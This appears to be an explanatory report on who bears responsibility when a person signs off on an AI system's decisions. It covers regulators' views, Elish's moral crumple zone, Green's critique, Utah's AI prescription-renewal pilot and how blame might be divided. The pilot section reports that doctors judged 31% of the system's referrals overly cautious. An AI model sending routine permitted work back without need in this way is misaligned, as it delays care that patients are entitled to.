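State laws leave out many patients. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and these plans cover most people insured through a job. Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older people, follow federal rules that require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

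The federal government may also challenge the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The order does not itself cancel any state law. Rules about who may deny a claim might be harder to overturn than other AI laws, because states have long regulated insurance.

### What do financial regulators expect?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, questioned the value of human review. They suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

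Practitioners had raised similar doubts in February. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) summarise a meeting of a group that includes banks, technology companies and academics. Members thought that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms adopted AI agents and used them in markets instead of back offices. One expected errors to become hard to detect and suggested that firms might have to monitor each part of a system in real time instead of its outputs. Others warned that a "kill switch" could stop payments across the financial system along with the faulty AI. These were the members' own views, not the Bank's policy.

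The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation published in June 2026, retains human review and describes different forms of oversight for different uses. A person might approve every decision on health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed, but step into a chatbot's conversation only when a customer becomes frustrated. For AI agents, the FSB suggests requiring human approval for payments above a certain value and limiting the agents' direct access to payment systems.

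The FSB also asks for better evidence of effective review than most of the laws do. It wants firms to assess whether reviewers are effective, reward the quality of their decisions and analyse their overrides. It recommends investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations, as well as overrides that suggest the agent is badly suited to its task. It also says that the people who designed a system should not monitor it after it goes live. These recommendations are not binding, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks.

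In the EU, banks can satisfy the AI Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the financial rules on internal governance, but they still have to assign capable reviewers.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Britain has no AI-specific rules for finance, and its regulators do not plan to introduce any. They rely on existing rules, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which requires a bank or insurer to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

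Senior managers may delegate work, but they must choose a suitable person and oversee them properly. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects thousands of loan applications and a team of reviewers approves the rejections. The manager responsible for lending could not simply reply that a person had checked each application. A regulator could ask how many cases each reviewer had to handle, whether anyone measured their mistakes and what the manager did with the results.

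It is unclear how much checking would satisfy the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Addleshaw Goddard reports that a parliamentary committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle (2026), a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains that these findings do little to clarify what regulators expect.

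Until the FCA is more specific, managers have to decide for themselves what evidence to keep. They could probably show that they took reasonable steps more convincingly with test results on how many deliberately planted errors reviewers caught, and a record of what the firm changed afterwards, than with a policy that requires a signature on every decision.

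## How should responsibility be divided between the reviewer, the employer and the developer?

The reviewer who signed a wrong decision is easier to identify than whoever set their workload or introduced a fault into the software, so the reviewer may take more of the blame than they deserve. Critics of sign-off argue that this protects faulty systems and the organisations that use them. Defenders reply that a named person has a reason to check the work and can correct mistakes. Which side is right about a particular job depends mostly on what the reviewer could have done about the error.

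### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can serve a similar purpose. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and its designers.

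One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

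A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. But it also blamed their training, their instructions and the design of the control room. Operators at another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had made a similar mistake in 1977, and nobody had passed on a clear warning.

Case studies like this show how an operator can end up with the blame, but not how often this happens. The commission's report also shows that a thorough investigation can divide the blame more fairly. Few wrong benefit decisions or medical reports get such an investigation, so people may look only at the name on the document.

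### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined the legal side of the problem by reviewing 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made by a computer alone, some required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

Green argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they often follow bad advice, override good advice and get little reliable help from explanations. Green also argues that the policies allow governments to use controversial algorithms as long as a person oversees them. If the oversight doesn't work, the policy has removed an obstacle to using a flawed system without making it safer. Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers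 avoid responsibility.

Green would require institutions to justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process.

Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, which gave wrong results for people with irregular work. A reviewer could have corrected one debt notice, but only the institution could have abandoned the method. Anyone who had to defend the method publicly before it was used would have faced questions about casual workers.

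The first premise is too broad. Reviewers catch far more errors in some tasks than in others, and radiologists working with AI have found more cancers in breast screening. Prior approval also has weaknesses. An agency can write a persuasive defence of a bad system, and the supplier can change the software after the vote. Private companies have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. Green's proposal still allows reviewers, but it requires the agency to show that they can do the job, which few of the current laws require.

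### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

Blaming a reviewer for a mistake is fair if they could have known about it, had time to find it and had the power to stop it. Aristotle excused people for what they did under force or in ignorance, and much the same idea applies to reviewers.

A reviewer's responsibility depends on what they could have known, even if they didn't know it. Cases in which courts sanction lawyers for invented citations usually meet all three conditions, because the lawyer could have discovered the problem in minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island had a much better excuse, because the instrument they relied on was misleading.

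A reviewer who had no time to check a decision may still be at fault for signing a statement that they checked it. Signing a false statement is a separate wrong from missing an error, and it is less serious if the reviewer would have lost their job for refusing. An employer who wants reviewers to refuse to sign for checks they haven't done has to protect those who refuse.

These conditions help in judging three arguments for having a named signatory. One is that reviewers who could lose their licence over a careless approval are more likely to read the file. This is a good argument when the file contains the information they need to judge the output and they have time to read it. Otherwise the threat can't help them find errors, but it can make them reject correct outputs to protect themselves. In prescription renewals, some patients would then go without medicine they need.

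Blaming only the reviewer also gives everyone else less reason to prevent mistakes. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is usually the lawyer when a citation is invented, but it is the developer when a software fault affects 50 hospitals, because the developer can fix it once for all of them.

A signature also gives the person affected by a decision someone to appeal to. For an appeal, it matters more that this someone can change the decision than that they can be blamed for it. A different employee with more time and better evidence can hear the appeal, so an organisation can offer appeals without having anyone sign each decision. Appeals can't replace checking, though, because many people never learn that a decision was wrong.

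The third argument is that a person may know something the system doesn't. A family doctor may remember that a patient stopped taking a drug because it made them dizzy, even if nobody recorded it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a review by Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), adds that a predicted risk of death alone can't determine whether an operation is worthwhile for a particular patient. This is a strong reason to involve someone who knows the patient or can talk to them, but a much weaker reason to have a doctor sign who sees only what the AI system has collected.

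### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing an arrangement in which doctors would gradually stop approving each decision. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Patients verify their identity, photograph their prescription label or pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The system then renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start new treatments, change existing ones or handle controlled drugs.

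The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The pilot began in January 2026 and has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
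| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts differ. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which could mean many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases.

If doctors reviewed renewals for 250 patients, found no harmful ones and missed none, the state could be 95% confident only that the system harms fewer than about 1.2% of patients. With the same result for 1,250 patients, the limit would fall to about 0.24%.

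In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. The system referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

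These figures don't show how many errors the doctors would catch. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged cases on the information its system had gathered, so if the system failed to ask a question, the missing information could have misled them too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to a patient's existing health record, which would let both the system and the doctor check the patient's answers. Records would help most with problems patients don't know about, such as an abnormal blood test.

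The company and the state also differ over how quickly to make the system less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state's AI office welcomed the caution and said it was not rushing to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

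### Does Utah's review legitimise the system?

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects, drug interactions and whether the treatment still works.

State officials refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". This is close to what Green warns about, because the officials treated the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety without saying what share of errors the reviewer caught.

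Utah has otherwise done part of what Green proposes. Doctronic had to submit a safety plan, which several medical professionals reviewed before the launch. The company must send monthly reports, and the state can change or cancel the pilot. By about the third month, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and started an independent evaluation. But the pilot did not have public approval beforehand, and the board's objections might have been easier to address before patients began using the system.

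### Who pays if a renewal harms someone?

Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering its AI. But insurance normally helps a patient only if the company is liable, and Doctronic's liability is uncertain. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello points out in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Utah later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot.

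The doctor who signs a prescription normally answers for it. It is less clear who answers for one issued by AI. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Mello as saying that courts "have not worked that out", mainly because nobody has asked them to. The state's agreement with Doctronic does leave patients' legal remedies in place, so the company can't use it as a defence against an injured patient. The agreement also makes Doctronic cover any claims against the two state agencies involved.

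Under the agreement, the state also won't take action against a doctor's licence if their only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber and they have no direct contact with the patient or another health worker. This seems fair to the doctor, who had no chance to find any error. It also means that the patient can learn very little from the name on the prescription about who made the decision. A doctor who actually reviews a renewal might not have this protection, because they do more than serve as its named prescriber.

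Federal regulation is unsettled too. Doctronic treats its AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think the AI needs oversight from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

According to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch, so doctors were still approving every renewal. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still included Doctronic among the state's pilots on 9 October. The original agreement ran for 12 months, to late October, and allowed one extension of up to a year.

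Utah has meanwhile gone further with other companies. In October it approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first-time acne prescriptions, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A first prescription requires a diagnosis, not just a check that an existing treatment is still suitable, so good results for renewals would be weak evidence that AI can safely write first prescriptions.

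### When the developer accepts liability

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but many patients miss their eye examinations. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. The system then recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

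Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system.

The company accepted liability for the system's diagnostic performance and took out malpractice insurance. Abràmoff has argued that developers of autonomous medical AI should do this whenever clinics use their products properly. The American Medical Association adopted a similar position in 2019, reasoning that these developers are best placed to manage the risk of a misdiagnosis.

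This division fits the three conditions well. The person taking the photographs usually can't tell whether a retina is diseased, so blaming them for a missed diagnosis would be unfair. The developer chose the training data, tested the system and can correct it. The clinic can still be responsible for what it controls, such as screening the right kind of patient and arranging referrals.

Accepting liability does not guarantee compensation for every missed case. A system that detects 87% of cases will miss about 13 in 100 even when it works as tested. A patient among those 13 may be unable to show that the product was defective or that anyone was careless. A patient harmed by a doctor's reasonable mistake may also be unable to prove carelessness.

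The model is also harder to apply to broader tasks. Eye screening involves one question, and specialists can establish the right answer. A developer whose system drafts every kind of legal or medical document can't test it as thoroughly and would find it harder to insure.

### One error with four possible causes

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to prepare prescription renewals, and a doctor it employs must approve each one. A patient takes spironolactone, a heart and blood pressure drug that can raise potassium in the blood, and a recent test showed that the patient's potassium was dangerously high. The system recommends renewal anyway, the doctor approves it, and the patient ends up in hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm.

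There are four possible explanations:

- **Hidden software fault:** after an update, the system shows last year's normal result with this year's date.
- **Impossible workload:** the correct result is in the patient's record, which takes three minutes to open and read. The doctor has to approve 400 renewals in eight hours, or one every 72 seconds.
- **Missing training:** the system can't read results from outside laboratories. The developer told the clinic this clearly, but the clinic never told the doctor.
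- **Ignored evidence:** the high result is in red beside the approval button. The doctor has ten minutes and can refuse, but approves the renewal without a reason.

Applying the three conditions gives roughly this division:

| Cause | What the doctor lacked | Developer | Clinic | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden software fault | A way to know | Most of the responsibility | Some, if it ignored earlier reports of wrong dates | None |
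| Impossible workload | Time | Some, because its system made a wrong recommendation | Most | Little, unless they could safely have refused or raised the alarm |
| Missing training | Knowledge of the system's limits | Some, if the screen implied that the results were complete | Most | Little, unless something else should have made them suspicious |
| Ignored evidence | Nothing | Some, because its system made a wrong recommendation | Little, unless it knew the doctor often did this | Most |

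The doctor's signature is the same in all four cases, so it can't show who was responsible. An investigator would need to know what the screen showed, which version of the software was running, how many cases the doctor had that day and what training they had. The clinic and the developer would hold most of this evidence. If they haven't kept it, the doctor may be unable to prove that the fault was hidden.

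Real cases often combine several causes. If the doctor had 72 seconds and the red warning was also on the screen, the workload would be a weak excuse, because noticing the warning would have taken only a moment. If the screen showed 20 red warnings for every patient and most were harmless, the developer and the clinic would deserve more of the blame.

### What would the law do?

A court would not necessarily divide responsibility in this way. In American malpractice law, a heavy workload may not excuse care that fell below the profession's standard. Employers normally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so the patient could usually claim against the clinic as well. The doctor could still be the only one who has to answer to a licensing board.

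In Utah, a jury can divide fault by percentage, and each defendant normally pays only its own share. If a jury awarded an injured patient $500,000 and put 60% of the fault on a bankrupt, uninsured developer, the patient could be unable to collect $300,000 of the award. A fair division of blame can therefore leave the injured person without full compensation unless every party has insurance.

The developer's liability is clearer in the EU. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. The developer can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. A patient harmed by the hidden software fault would have a fairly strong case under these rules, while the clinic would still be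 mainly responsible for an impossible workload.

The AI Act's duties to provide capable reviewers and suitable software are separate from these claims for compensation. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that the Act does not settle how clinicians, developers and institutions should share responsibility when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient. Gitau thinks new professional norms will be needed as well as clearer law.

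Leivaditis and colleagues propose separating duties that a professional can't delegate from responsibilities shared across the system. They warn against making surgeons solely responsible for failures in software, institutions or regulation. They would also judge an AI system by how much it influences decisions in practice, even if its official role is only to advise. By that measure, a system whose recommendations doctors approve in 72 seconds has great influence, and the clinic should accept more responsibility for its errors.

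A clinic and a developer could divide much of this responsibility by contract without waiting for new laws. The developer could accept liability for wrong recommendations when the clinic follows the developer's instructions, while the clinic accepts liability for workload and training. The doctor would remain responsible for ignoring evidence they had time to consider. The contract would divide the costs between the two organisations, but it couldn't bind a licensing board or take away the patient's right to sue.
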